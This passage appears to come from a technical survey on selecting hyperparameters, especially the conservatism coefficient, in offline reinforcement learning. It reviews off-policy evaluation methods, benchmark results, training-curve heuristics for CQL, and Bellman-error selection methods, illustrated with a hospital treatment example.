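These assumptions are hardest to meet for candidates trained with little conservatism. Such a candidate often takes actions that are rare in the log, so its coverage ratio can be very large, or infinite if it takes an action that never appears there. The ratio approaches 1 as conservatism increases. Estimates from the log are therefore accurate for the most conservative candidates in a sweep and poor for the least conservative, whose critics are also most likely to overestimate value.

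A critic can also be badly wrong and still have no Bellman error on the log. Suppose a logged action earns no immediate reward and leads to a state where the critic values an unlogged action at 0.95. With no discounting, the Bellman error is zero if the critic also values the logged action at 0.95. The unlogged action may really be worth 0.55, but the log has no data that would reveal the error. The assumption that the log covers the candidates rules out this case, but a user can't check that assumption for an action that the log doesn't contain.

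Strong conservatism can also violate the assumption that the critic is nearly correct. CQL moves its values away from their targets by design. In the example with two treatments, this produces an average squared Bellman error of 1.78α², measured against the averages in the log. The error is smallest at α = 0 whether the less common treatment is really better or worse, so a selector that minimized it would remove the penalty in either case.

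Before selecting a policy, a hospital could discard every candidate that departs too far from its logged data. The estimates for the remaining candidates would be more reliable, but the hospital would have to set the limit, which again means deciding how conservative to be.

### Guarantees for choosing a model

An *oracle inequality* guarantees that a selector does nearly as well as someone who knew the best option in advance. Lee, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization*, asked whether such a guarantee is possible when choosing between models of the reward in problems with a single decision. A good choice has to balance how closely a model can fit the truth, how much data it needs, and how well the log covers the policy used for comparison. Lee, Tucker and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always balance all three, even when each model extends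 a simpler one.

The proof uses two treatments with very unequal amounts of data. Suppose the log has a million records of treatment a and ten of treatment b, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. If b is either 0.16 better or 0.16 worse than a, any rule has an average loss of at least 0.04 in one of the two cases. For someone who knew which model to use, the bound on the loss would be on the order of 0.001 in both cases. Making the amounts of data more unequal can make this gap as large as desired.

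Dropping any one of the three requirements makes guarantees possible. If every model can represent the truth, for example, a selector can take the action with the highest pessimistic estimate from any model. If the selector does not have to exploit good coverage of a particular policy, it can compare prediction errors on held-out data, but its guarantee then depends on the worst coverage of any policy, which gives up the main benefit of pessimism.

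Lee, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, accepted that sacrifice and extended the result to sequences of decisions. They had to deal with a flaw in the obvious measure of Bellman error, the average squared gap. It includes the effect of chance, so a useless critic can score as well as a correct one. Suppose half of the patients in some state recover and half die. A correct critic values the state at 0.5, then values recovering patients at 1 and dying patients at 0. Its average squared gap is 0.25 at the earlier step and zero at the later one. For a useless critic that always predicts 0.5, the gap is zero at the earlier step and 0.25 at the later one, so the two critics tie.

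ModBE avoids this by giving different models the same targets. It takes a series of models, each containing the previous one, and trains a critic with the smallest on 80% of the data. It then fits the larger models to that critic's targets and compares all the errors on the remaining 20%. Chance affects every model's error in the same way, so the differences are informative. ModBE moves to the next larger model only if some larger model reduces the error by more than a set tolerance.

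With n records per step, ModBE's loss is at most of order 1/√n, the same order as if the user had known the smallest Bellman-complete model in advance. If none of the models is complete, the bound has an additional term that more data can't remove. BVFT, an earlier method that compares critics in pairs, can choose among more general settings, but its guaranteed error shrinks only as n^(−1/4). A hundred times as much data reduces this error to about a third, compared with a tenth for ModBE.

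ModBE's guarantee covers the choice of model, such as the size of a network, but not the choice of α. It also assumes that the log covers every possible policy. With such a log and a suitable model, ordinary fitted Q-iteration works without a conservatism penalty, so the guarantee applies where α matters least.

### Guarantees for the evaluator's own settings

Other proofs concern the settings of the evaluation method, which a hospital would also have to choose. *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (Miyaguchi, 2022) derives four methods for choosing FQE's settings from the log, and some of these methods have no settings of their own. The error bound includes a term that shrinks as n^(−1/4), and the whole bound is multiplied by a measure of how far the policy's states and actions differ from the log's. The guarantee applies only if everything the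 policy would do had some chance of appearing in the log.

van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, proved an oracle inequality that holds even if none of the candidate critics is correct. Their method multiplies each critic's gap on held-out records by the difference between that critic and a rival, then averages the products without squaring the gap. In the example of the patients who recover or die, the correct critic averages zero against the useless one, while the useless one averages 0.25 per patient against the correct one. This breaks the tie. The full method also subtracts a penalty that allows for the rivals being wrong, and it judges each critic by its worst comparison.

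The simpler version of the method requires a condition on how the Bellman update changes the differences between critics. A weighted version removes that condition, but it has to estimate how often the policy would visit each logged state and action, so it depends on overlap between the policy and the log. Both versions choose the best critic for evaluating one fixed policy. To compare ten values of α, a hospital would have to run the tournament ten times, once for each policy, and the least conservative policies would still have the least overlap with the log.

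## Experiments that rank policies by off-policy evaluation

The worst cases in the proofs may be uncommon, so researchers have also used simulators to measure how well off-policy evaluation ranks policies people actually train. The rankings range from nearly perfect to no better than chance.

### How fitted Q-evaluation works

Most of these experiments use FQE. Its training target resembles the one in Q-learning, but the policy π is fixed, and the next action is the one π would take instead of the one with the highest value:

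Q(s, a) → r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

For tasks with a fixed number of decisions, Liu and colleagues describe a version that starts with the last decision. It fits a critic to the rewards that followed that decision, uses that critic to compute targets for the previous decision, and continues back to the first. The policy's estimated return is the critic's value for the policy's first action.

Suppose patients stay for two hours. The policy gives a drug to everyone in the first hour and only to unstable patients in the second. In the log, 60% of the unstable patients who received the drug in the second hour survived, as did 90% of the stable patients who didn't receive it. For the first hour, FQE assigns a target of 0.9 to each patient who became stable and 0.6 to each who did not, regardless of how the doctors treated them in the second hour. If half of those who received the drug in the first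 hour became stable, the policy's estimated return is 0.75.

FQE can therefore learn from patients whose treatment matched the policy for only part of their stay. But the value of 0.6 comes only from unstable patients who received the drug. If the log had none, the network would extrapolate a value from other patients, and the error would enter the targets for the first hour. FQE doesn't take a maximum over actions, which removes one source of overestimation. But offline training often selects the policy's actions because a critic trained on the same log rated them highly, and FQE's critic may make similar mistakes.

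With neural networks, FQE makes many small updates on random batches of records, and its value estimates can diverge. Liu and colleagues rejected any policy whose estimate exceeded the highest possible return by more than 100. This rule needs no online evaluation, but it doesn't detect wrong estimates below that threshold.

### Estimators that reweight the log

*Importance sampling*, the reweighting described earlier, counts a logged outcome more if the policy was more likely than the doctors to take the same actions. It needs action probabilities, and a policy that outputs one exact motor command doesn't have them. In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) added a little random noise to such policies so that they could use importance sampling.

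A *doubly robust* estimator starts with the values from FQE and corrects them with reweighted records. If FQE predicts that 60% of a group of patients will survive and only 50% do, the correction lowers the estimate by an amount that depends on how likely the policy is to choose the treatments those patients received. In principle, the result is accurate if either the values or the weights are correct.

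*DICE* methods estimate the coverage ratio of each logged state and action directly, then average the logged rewards using these ratios as weights. This avoids multiplying weights over many decisions, but learning the ratios involves minimizing over one set of parameters while maximizing over another, which can be difficult with neural networks.

### Reliable rankings on simulated robots

Paine and colleagues published the most encouraging results in 2020. They used ten simulated tasks: four with simple bodies such as a pole on a cart, four in which a robot arm handles objects, and two in which a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom runs using images from its own camera. The logs came from whole training runs, so they included both failed and successful attempts.

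For each task, Paine and colleagues trained 256 policies with three algorithms. Behavior cloning, which produced 64 of the policies, only imitates the logged actions. Critic regularized regression (CRR), which produced 128, also imitates them but gives more weight to actions with high estimated values. D4PG, which produced the other 64, maximizes the critic's value with nothing to keep the policy near the logged actions. The policies differed in network width and depth, learning rate and length of training. The CRR policies also used two values of β, a setting in the formula that weights the logged actions. To learn the true ranking, Paine and colleagues ran each policy for 100 episodes.

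The first ranking used the critics from training, which overestimated the values of nearly all the policies. The overestimates were largest for D4PG, smaller for CRR and smallest for behavior cloning. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG's own critics made it look like the best of the three algorithms when it was the worst.

They then trained a new critic for every policy with FQE. This reduced the overestimation on all tasks, and the rank correlation for behavior cloning and CRR exceeded 0.9 on most of them. Regret at 5 was often close to zero for these two algorithms. But FQE still greatly overestimated the values of D4PG's policies on the humanoid tasks, where the rank correlation was low both among those policies and across all three algorithms. Still, choosing among D4PG's policies with FQE usually gave a better policy than the one of median value.

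The critic's average value at the start of an episode ranked policies best. Its average value over all logged states ranked them slightly less well, and the average error of its one-step predictions ranked them much less well. Soft off-policy classification compares the critic's values for actions in successful episodes with its values for all logged actions. It requires a threshold for success, and Paine and colleagues used whichever threshold worked best. Even with that threshold, it ranked policies less well than the starting value on nearly every task.

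This is good evidence for using FQE to choose a network size or a stopping point. It is weaker evidence for using FQE to choose a conservatism coefficient, because the study tested only two values of β and the other two algorithms had no such coefficient. Comparing the three algorithms is most like choosing a coefficient, since they range from pure imitation to no constraint, and FQE ranked them badly on the humanoid tasks. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* also objects that newer algorithms have since outperformed the ones in the study.

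### CQL policies on Atari games

Liu and colleagues (2026) trained CQL policies for the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest with several values of the conservatism coefficient α and several lengths of training, then evaluated each policy with FQE on five datasets. They scored FQE's rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The correlation was 0.12 for Seaquest and 0.02 for Breakout, so FQE ordered about 56% and 51% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance.

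The figure's caption gives 90 policies, but the settings listed in the appendix (three values of α and 20 lengths of training) would produce only 60. Each point in the figure pairs one policy with one dataset. If the correlation was computed over all the points together, some of the disorder comes from comparing estimates made on different datasets, which a hospital with only one dataset would never need to do.

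A second experiment avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues sampled a million steps from different stages of another program's training, trained CQL on half of them, and kept the other half for selecting policies. They set α to 0.5, 4 or 5, and chose separately among policies from the first and second halves of training. Neither FQE nor their own method, which uses Bellman errors, consistently beat a random choice. FQE's regret also varied widely with the evaluation data.

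FQE did much better on two simple control problems in the same paper, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed arm. The 90 candidates were also CQL policies, with five values of α from 0 to 1. On one dataset that covered all of them well, FQE's regret was small when there were enough episodes. But Liu and colleagues collected that dataset by running a mixture of the candidates, which a hospital can't do without trying its candidates on patients.

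When FQE chose badly on these problems, it was often because it had greatly overestimated a single policy. Such an error does more harm when choosing one policy than when choosing several. Liu and colleagues got better results by using FQE only to pick ten of the 90 policies and then choosing among those by Bellman error.

### The same estimators on better and worse logs

DOPE, a 2021 benchmark from Fu and colleagues, compares estimators under favorable and unfavorable conditions. The favorable half uses nine tasks from RL Unplugged, with logs from whole training runs and candidates trained on those same logs by four offline algorithms. The unfavorable half uses D4RL, whose logs include random actions and human demonstrations. Most of its candidates are snapshots of policies that learned by trial and error in the simulator, so nothing kept them close to the logged behavior. Each task has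 10 to 96 candidates, and Fu and colleagues ran each candidate for at least 1,000 episodes.

Rank correlation was 0.69 in the favorable half and 0.25 in the unfavorable one. In the favorable half, FQE and learned models of the environment clearly beat importance sampling and DICE. In the unfavorable half, one version of FQE had the lowest absolute error and regret at 1, but importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator had higher rank correlations. In the ant mazes, only importance sampling had a consistently positive correlation. No method was reliably robust to a change of dataset.

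A D4RL user would normally choose among policies trained offline, which tend to stay closer to the logged data than DOPE's snapshots do. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this case on five D4RL datasets. They trained IQL and ReBRAC with combinations of settings suggested in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which gave ten selection problems. They counted a correlation as strong if it was above 0.5 and statistically significant. The correlation was strong on four of the ten problems for FQE, one each for importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator, none for a DICE method, and six for the researchers' own method, TOReL.

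These correlations use values rather than ranks, so one policy with a huge overestimate can lower the correlation even if the ordering is otherwise good. Fellows and colleagues also trained each setting only once to limit computation, so the true returns include some chance variation. Their results are still more relevant to choosing a coefficient than those from either half of DOPE.

*Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports worse results for FQE, based on 20 policies for each of 32 D4RL tasks. The correlation between FQE's estimates and the true returns averaged 0.01 and was negative on 15 of the tasks.

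### Why the results differ

The studies use different candidates, logs and versions of FQE.

| Study | Candidates | Log used for evaluation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paine and colleagues | Behavior cloning and CRR, mostly with different networks and training | Whole training runs | FQE rank correlation above 0.9 on most tasks |
| Fu and colleagues, RL Unplugged | Four offline algorithms | Whole training runs | Rank correlation 0.69 |
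| Fu and colleagues, D4RL | Mostly snapshots of online training | Random, partly trained, expert and human data | Rank correlation 0.25 |
| Fellows and colleagues | IQL and ReBRAC with different settings | Five D4RL datasets | Strong FQE correlation on 4 of 10 problems |
| Liu and colleagues, simple control | CQL with five values of α | Runs of the candidates themselves | Small FQE regret |
| Liu and colleagues, Atari | CQL with three values of α | Samples from another program's training | FQE not consistently better than chance |

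A rank correlation depends on the candidates as well as the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the candidates' true returns have a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation between estimated and true returns is about 0.95. If the true returns have a standard deviation of 0.05, the correlation is about 0.45, although the evaluator is equally accurate. Paine and colleagues used learning rates that differed by a factor of 100, so some of their candidates were probably much worse than others and easy to identify. A careful user would discard such policies early and then have to choose among more similar ones.

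Too little variation in the policies' true scores probably doesn't explain the Atari results, though. The Breakout plot covers true scores from about 0 to 1.5, so there were large differences for FQE to detect.

Coverage is a better explanation. FQE did well when the log came from the candidates themselves, and the estimators in DOPE did better when the candidates had learned from the same broad logs used to evaluate them. But neither comparison isolates coverage, because Atari differs from balancing a pole in many ways, and the two halves of DOPE use different tasks as well as different logs.

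Results also depend on how the evaluator is implemented. DOPE includes two versions of FQE, with different loss functions and network outputs, that perform noticeably differently on some tasks. d3rlpy's *Offline Policy Selection*, the documentation for a widely used software library, states that FQE usually works with discrete actions but seems to need some tuning with continuous ones. The two main experiments had the opposite results. Liu and colleagues used this library on Atari, where actions are discrete, and got poor rankings, while Paine and colleagues used their own code on continuous tasks and got good ones. The type of action therefore does not reliably predict whether FQE will work.

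### How the error depends on the coefficient

Random errors make any ranking less precise, but here overestimation also tends to increase as a lower coefficient makes the policies less conservative. Paine and colleagues saw this pattern across their three algorithms, even after FQE had reduced the overestimates.

Ranking CQL policies by their own critics adds another bias in favor of a small α. In the tabular case described earlier, CQL finds the policy that maximizes return in the empirical model minus a penalty proportional to α. Raising α lowers this penalized return for every policy that departs from the log and raises it for none, so the maximum can't increase. A higher α therefore produces a lower estimate even when it produces a better policy.

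The example with two treatments shows both biases. Treatment a is worth 1.0. Treatment b averages 1.5 in the log, but its true value may be 1.5 or 0.5. The values in the table are for the version in which the policy changes gradually with α, and they hold if FQE reproduces the log's averages exactly.

| α | Share of patients given b | CQL critic's estimate | FQE estimate | True return if b is worth 1.5 | True return if b is worth 0.5 |
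|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.025 | 100% | 1.28 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1125 | 30% | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 10.5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The CQL critic's estimate falls with α in both cases. FQE removes the effect of the penalty, so its estimates are exact if b is worth 1.5. But if b is worth 0.5, FQE ranks the policies in the reverse of their true order, because it relies on the same ten lucky patients who made b look good during training.

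Keeping half of the log for evaluation would help, since good luck in one half doesn't carry over to the other. But each half would then have fewer records of rare actions. Suppose b is really worth 0.5 and the hospital collects a new log of the same size, with individual outcomes again having a standard deviation of 3. With five held-out records of b and 45 of a, b would still look better about 36% of the time. The estimates for the policies that use b most would depend most heavily on those five records.

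The critic's estimate can be misleading in the same way with neural networks. In the Walker2d runs described earlier, the policy trained without the conservative penalty failed but had the higher critic estimate, so ranking the two policies by their own critics would have selected it.

A critic's own values can still help rank policies in some applications. *From Observation to Intervention*, a study of how long buses should wait at stops, trained policies with various settings and ranked them by their critics' average values at the end of training. The rank correlation between these values and returns over 100 simulated episodes was 0.67, well above chance. A poor policy could still rank near the top, especially if some settings change how pessimistic the critic is.

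Paine and colleagues recommend algorithms that keep the policy near the log, because FQE can then rank the resulting policies more reliably. This is sensible advice for choosing the remaining settings, but it partly decides how conservative the policy will be before FQE has compared any policies. Discarding candidates that depart too far from the log has the same effect.

### The evaluator's own settings

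FQE also needs a network size, a learning rate and a number of updates. Choosing these by comparing estimates with real outcomes would require the online evaluation that FQE is supposed to replace.

Fellows and colleagues describe Paine and colleagues' 2020 method as requiring online tuning of FQE's settings, but Paine and colleagues report using the default settings of an existing CRR implementation for every task: a network with 1,024 hidden units and four blocks, a learning rate of 0.0001, and 250,000 updates. They varied only the number of updates, and only on the four simplest tasks. This made little difference, except that estimates for D4PG eventually diverged on the cart-and-pole task.

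The criticism may still be partly right, because the default settings may reflect earlier tuning. CRR's developers had used the same robot-arm logs, so any tuning they did in the simulator could have benefited the FQE experiments. A hospital has no comparable defaults for its own patients. Paine and colleagues describe choosing FQE's settings as an open problem.

Liu and colleagues fixed the network in advance because they knew of no sound way to select it. Fu and colleagues tuned one of their reweighting methods on the cart-pole task using the policies' true returns, then kept those settings for all the other tasks. Fellows and colleagues took the settings for their comparison from DOPE. Borrowing settings requires no trials on the new task, but it assumes that what worked on one task will work on another.

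An unsuitable evaluator can fail completely. In *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023), FQE diverged on D4RL logs for Hopper and Walker2d. A clipped version didn't diverge but was still highly unstable. The paper's method, which first learns a new representation of states and actions for FQE to use, was much more stable. It was also more data-efficient than plain FQE for a wide variety of its own settings. Settings must still be chosen for a method like this, but a bad choice does less harm.

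Another remedy is to make the evaluator conservative. In *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning*, adding a penalty for overestimation to FQE raised its average correlation with true returns from 0.01 to 0.37 and reduced the number of tasks with a negative correlation from 15 to 4. The penalty's weight, η, which the researchers set to 1 throughout, is another conservatism coefficient. If it is too low, the evaluator overrates policies that are not conservative enough, and if it is too high, the evaluator may reject policies that depart from the logged data in ways that improve on it.

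*Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) trains a model to rank policies, using example policies whose true ranks are known. The researchers obtained those ranks by running each policy for 100 episodes in the environment. The method could suit an organization that has already deployed many policies, but a hospital considering its first policy would have no examples to train on.

Newer estimators have the same difficulty. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (Biswas, Li and Zhu, 2026) combines one-step and two-step prediction errors. Looking two steps ahead can reduce the error caused by too simple a critic, but it multiplies two importance weights, which makes the estimate noisier. A mixing weight between 0 and 1 sets the balance, and its best value depends on the environment, the critic and the data. Biswas and colleagues say that choosing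 this weight from logged data is itself a hard model-selection problem, and they report results for a range of values instead of solving it.

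## Selection by training curves, Bellman errors and learned models

A hospital that doesn't trust its off-policy estimates could instead examine how each policy's training went, check how well each critic agrees with the log, or try the policies on patients simulated by a model learned from the log. Researchers have built selection methods on all three, and each method works in some tests and fails in others.

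### Reading CQL's training curves

In *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021) gave rules for improving CQL by watching it train. They argued that a user needs to know only which change would improve a policy, not how good the policy is. In their terms, a run that produces a poor policy overfits if its training loss is very low and underfits if the loss is high. Checking either definition requires running the policy, so the rules rely on signs that appear during training.

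Under these rules, the main sign of overfitting is that the critic's average value for the logged actions rises and then falls. CQL pushes this average up, so it should rise as training proceeds. It probably falls because the penalty has made the values of other actions extremely low, which also lowers the targets for earlier steps. The logged actions then have the highest values in most states, and the policy drifts toward imitating them.

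Kumar and colleagues proved, for a tabular critic that starts at zero and for rewards of 0 or 1, that this average can't fall while it is below the log's average return. A fall therefore suggests that training has already found a better policy than the behavior policy, so they recommend the policy from the peak. But the theorem only establishes when a fall is possible and doesn't guarantee a good policy at the peak. If the critic overestimates unlogged actions, the average can exceed the log's return even when training has found no such policy.

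The rules are:

| Sign during training | Diagnosis | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Average logged value rises, then falls | Overfitting | Use the policy from the peak, or retrain with a more restricted critic |
| Bellman error or CQL penalty is high, but falls with a larger network | Underfitting | Use a larger policy network, a regularizer that helps the critic tell states apart, or both |
| Average logged value still falls after restricting the critic | α too high | Lower α and retrain |
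| CQL penalty stays high even with a larger network | α too low | Raise α until the penalty term is below zero |

Restricting the critic means adding dropout or an information bottleneck. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. An information bottleneck adds noise to the network's internal representation of each state and limits how much detail it can carry.

A user also has to decide when a Bellman error counts as high. One test is to multiply it by the number of steps in the task and compare the result with the range of possible returns. In a 30-step task with a reward of at most 1 per step, an error of 1 to 2 per step could add up to 30 to 60, while two policies' returns can differ by at most 30. A critic with errors that large is little help in judging which policy is better.

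### Results on simulated and real robot arms

In the simulated tasks, a robot arm used camera images to put an object in a tray or take one out of a drawer. With only 50 or 100 logged attempts, the average value rose and then fell, and the policy from the peak was close to the best of the run. An information bottleneck removed the fall and improved the results. With 10 or more kinds of object, the average didn't fall but the Bellman error was high. In that case, a larger policy network and the regularizer improved the results, as expected from the rules.

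Kumar and colleagues trained policies for a real Sawyer arm on logs of 100 attempts at each of two tasks, putting a lid on a pot and opening a drawer. Standard CQL failed all 12 trials of each task. The training curves indicated underfitting, so they increased the policy network from three convolutional layers to nine. The new policies succeeded in 9 of 12 trials with the lid and 8 of 12 with the drawer. This improvement is far too large to be luck, and they achieved it without testing intermediate versions on the robot.

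A second real arm, a WidowX, learned to pick up and place objects from 200 attempts by a noisy script that succeeded 35% of the time. Its training curve showed overfitting, with a peak just before the 50th checkpoint.

| Training | Epoch 50 | Epoch 75 | Epoch 100 | Epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| CQL with information bottleneck | 3 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

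The rules would have selected epoch 50 for standard CQL and, for CQL with the bottleneck, any of the later checkpoints, where the average value had leveled off. These were good choices, although with nine trials per policy, the difference between 7 successes and 4 could easily be due to chance.

### Whether the curves can set α

All these experiments used α = 1, which Kumar and colleagues took unchanged from earlier work on similar tasks. The results on real robots therefore support the rules for network size, regularization and stopping time, but not the two rules for α. Kumar and colleagues tested the α rules separately in simulation, with α set to 0, 0.01, 0.1, 2, 10 and 50.

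The curves clearly showed when α was too low. At α = 0 the critic's values diverged. At α = 0.01 they were stable, but the penalty term stayed near zero even with a larger network, which under the rules means α should be raised. Both settings produced poor policies. Checking only for divergence, as in the early trials of CQL's budget τ, would have missed the failure at 0.01.

The curves were much less informative about values of α that were too high. The average logged value rose and then fell at 0.1, 2, 10 and 50, a 500-fold range. At 50 no checkpoint performed well, because the policy was close to imitation. The rule for lowering α would correctly move a user away from 50, but the same rise and fall would still appear at 2 and 0.1. The rule also depends on whether restricting the critic solves the problem, and the information bottleneck did improve the policy at 0.1 and 2 but not at 10.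 However, that improvement was measured in the simulator, which a hospital wouldn't have.

In these tasks, α settings from 0.1 to 2 all gave reasonable policies, so a user mainly needed to rule out very low values. Kumar and colleagues expected α to need more attention when the data is very diverse or comes from a narrow expert. Their data came from scripts that succeeded in 30% to 40% of attempts, and was neither very diverse nor from a narrow expert.

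In the earlier example with two treatments, CQL raises the estimate for a and lowers the estimate for b. These changes cancel when weighted by each treatment's share of the log, so the average logged value is 1.05 for every α. The main sign in the training curves is therefore the same whether α is 0 or 5, and can't help choose between them.

The penalty term, which is the plain average of the two estimates minus 1.05, does change with α. It equals 0.2 − 1.78α and falls below zero at α = 0.1125, exactly where the policy switches from b to a. A table already fits the log perfectly, so a larger network couldn't reduce the term, and a user who followed the rule for low values would raise α past 0.1125 and choose a. Choosing a is right if b is really worth 0.5, but loses 0.5 if b is worth 1.5. The rule treats a higher value for less common actions as an error to remove, even when those actions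 really are better.

The rules also assume a method whose penalty affects the critic's estimates of future reward, such as CQL or the version of BRAC that penalizes the critic. Kumar and colleagues adapted the overfitting rules to that version of BRAC and, on a simulated drawer task, chose policies close to the best of each run. They say the workflow doesn't apply to BCQ, BEAR or TD3+BC, which restrict only the current action, because there is no reason to expect the same training curves.

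### Choosing the lowest and steadiest values

Another rule compares complete runs with different settings. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, used it for a method that learns a model of the environment from the log and trains a policy partly on experience simulated in that model. To keep the policy from exploiting the model's mistakes, the method also trains the model to make the policy do badly. The model's loss is

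λ · (the policy's value in the model) − (average log-probability of the logged transitions)

The first term makes the model pessimistic wherever the logged data doesn't constrain it, and the second keeps it accurate on that data. The weight λ is this method's conservatism coefficient, and setting it to 0 gives an ordinary model.

Rigter and colleagues trained each dataset with three combinations of λ and k, the number of steps in each simulated episode: λ = 0.0003 with k = 2, λ = 0.0003 with k = 5, and λ = 0 with k = 5. Their offline rule selects the combination with the lowest

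average Q at the end of training + variance of that average over the last 100 iterations

The reasoning is that a well-regularized critic has low and stable values. This is almost the reverse of the rule for choosing CQL's checkpoints, which picks the highest average value. The two rules are compatible because the CQL rule compares checkpoints within a single run, while this one compares runs with different amounts of pessimism. What a critic's average value means therefore depends on which comparison is being made.

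The table compares the offline rule with picking the best combination in the simulator. The last column shows results without pessimism, keeping the episode length that had worked best in the simulator.

| Tasks | Chosen in the simulator | Chosen by the offline rule | λ = 0 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 running-robot logs, total score | 826.2 | 785.5 | 694.4 |
| 6 ant-maze logs, total score | 67.0 | 37.8 | 45.8 |

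On the running robots, the rule lost 5% of the total and kept most of the benefit of pessimism. It chose the same combination as the simulator on six of the 12 logs, compared with four expected by chance. The total rose by 6 points on those six logs, where only the random seeds differed, and fell by 47 points on the other six. Of those 47 points, 24 were lost on the three logs of random actions, where the rule never chose the best combination.

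On the ant mazes, the rule lost 44% of the total and did slightly worse than using no pessimism. That slight gap means little because the scores are so low and vary so much between seeds. The method scored at most 25 on any maze, and a selection rule can't help much when all the candidates are poor.

The short list of candidate settings probably matters more than the rule for choosing among them. More pessimism lowers the critic's values, so a rule that selects for low values will tend to pick the most pessimistic setting available. In the two-treatment example, it would pick the highest available α whether b is better or worse than a. Rigter and colleagues observed that training can become unstable and values extremely negative if λ is too high. They avoided this by considering only two settings of λ, 0 and one they had already found to work on most tasks.

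The rule also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the average by 10 but the variance by 100, so a hospital that switched its rewards from fractions to percentages could get a different choice from otherwise identical runs.

### Removing chance from Bellman errors

Bellman errors measure how well a critic agrees with the log, but the plain average of their squares also includes the effect of chance. A useless critic can therefore score as well as a correct one, as in the earlier example of patients who recover or die.

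BVFT averages over similar records to even out random variation in their outcomes. Zhang and Jiang (2021) applied it to policy selection in *Towards Hyperparameter-Free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. For each pair of candidate critics, BVFT groups the logged states and actions so that both critics are nearly constant within each group. It then averages the targets in each group and measures how far each critic is from those averages. A critic's score is its largest distance across all pairs, and the method selects the critic with the lowest score.

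The user has to decide how finely to divide the values. If values run from 0 to 1 and each critic's range is cut into steps of 0.1, there are at most 100 groups. With steps of 0.01 there can be 10,000, and in a log of 10,000 records many groups may contain a single patient. In those groups nothing cancels, and BVFT becomes the plain squared gap. This is probably why BVFT did about as well as the plain gap in three of four environments tested by Liu and colleagues. BVFT picks the resolution from a preset list, but its published code uses different lists for different environments, so the user still has a setting to choose. BVFT also compares every critic with every other, which takes about 8,100 comparisons for 90 candidates.

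Liu and colleagues proposed a cheaper method called Identifiable Bellman Error Selection (IBES). For each logged step, let δ be the reward plus the critic's value for the next state, minus its value for the current state and action. IBES trains a separate network g to predict δ from the current state and action, then scores the critic by the average of

2 · g(s, a) · δ − g(s, a)²

The network can't predict the random part of the gap, so it learns only the systematic part. If g exactly equals the average δ for each state and action, the score equals the true squared Bellman error, without the random variation.

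In the example, the correct critic's δ at the first step is 0.5 or −0.5, depending on chance, so the best prediction is g = 0 and the score is 0 instead of 0.25. The useless critic always predicts 0.5, so its δ at the second step is 0.5 for every recovering patient and −0.5 for every dying one. The network can distinguish these patients, so it predicts δ correctly and the score is 0.25. This breaks the tie in favor of the correct critic.

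IBES needs a network g of suitable size. If g is large enough to memorize each record, it equals δ and the formula gives δ², which is the plain squared gap again. If g is too small, it misses real errors. A user can choose the size by ordinary held-out testing, training networks of several sizes on one part of the log and keeping the one that predicts δ best on the rest. This works because the targets δ are fixed numbers computed from the log. FQE has no equivalent test, because its training targets depend on the network being trained.

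Predicting the gap is also easier than predicting the whole target, which is what the earlier method Supervised Bellman Validation (SBV) does. If a critic is nearly correct, its gaps are near zero everywhere, and even a small network can represent them.

### IBES on simple control problems

Liu and colleagues tested these methods on the pole and jointed-arm problems described earlier, with and without randomness in the actions. They trained a good policy, made it act at random 40% of the time, and recorded 300 episodes. They then trained the 90 CQL candidates on this log, combining the five values of α with three learning rates, three network sizes and two training lengths.

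The Bellman-error methods all reached about the same regret with enough data, but with less data IBES did clearly better than SBV and better than a version of IBES that predicted whole targets. Choosing the network size on held-out data also helped. A fixed size of 32 units did badly in the random environments even with many episodes, and a fixed size of 256 needed more data than the version whose size was chosen on held-out data.

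FQE did well when the log came from a mixture of the candidates, but IBES did better when the log also included runs by a near-optimal policy, especially on the pole-balancing task. This fits the theory, in which Bellman-error selection requires the log to cover an optimal policy as well as the candidates. IBES also often did better than FQE when the log had few episodes.

Letting FQE pick ten policies and IBES choose among them did better than either method alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that within a group of decent policies, the critic with the smallest Bellman error is more likely to be near optimal. Using both in this order is sensible because FQE fails on policies that the log doesn't cover, while IBES fails when none of the critics is close to correct.

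IBES had that second problem on Atari, where neither method reliably beat a random choice. Among policies from the first half of training on Breakout, IBES tended to select the least trained, because their critics had small values and therefore small Bellman errors. When rewards are rare, a critic that values everything at about zero has almost no Bellman error.

α was one of the settings in the control experiments, but the results give little guidance on choosing it, because the paper doesn't report which values each method selected and some of the other settings may have mattered more. CQL's penalty creates Bellman error by design, so among policies that differ only in α, a method like IBES should tend to select the lowest value. This may have done no harm here, because the training log contained so many random actions that even a critic trained without a penalty needed to extrapolate little.

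### Tournaments between critics

Tournament methods avoid training a second network. Pai Liu, Lingfeng Zhao and colleagues introduced LSTD-Tournament in 2025. Its simplest version selects the critic i with the lowest

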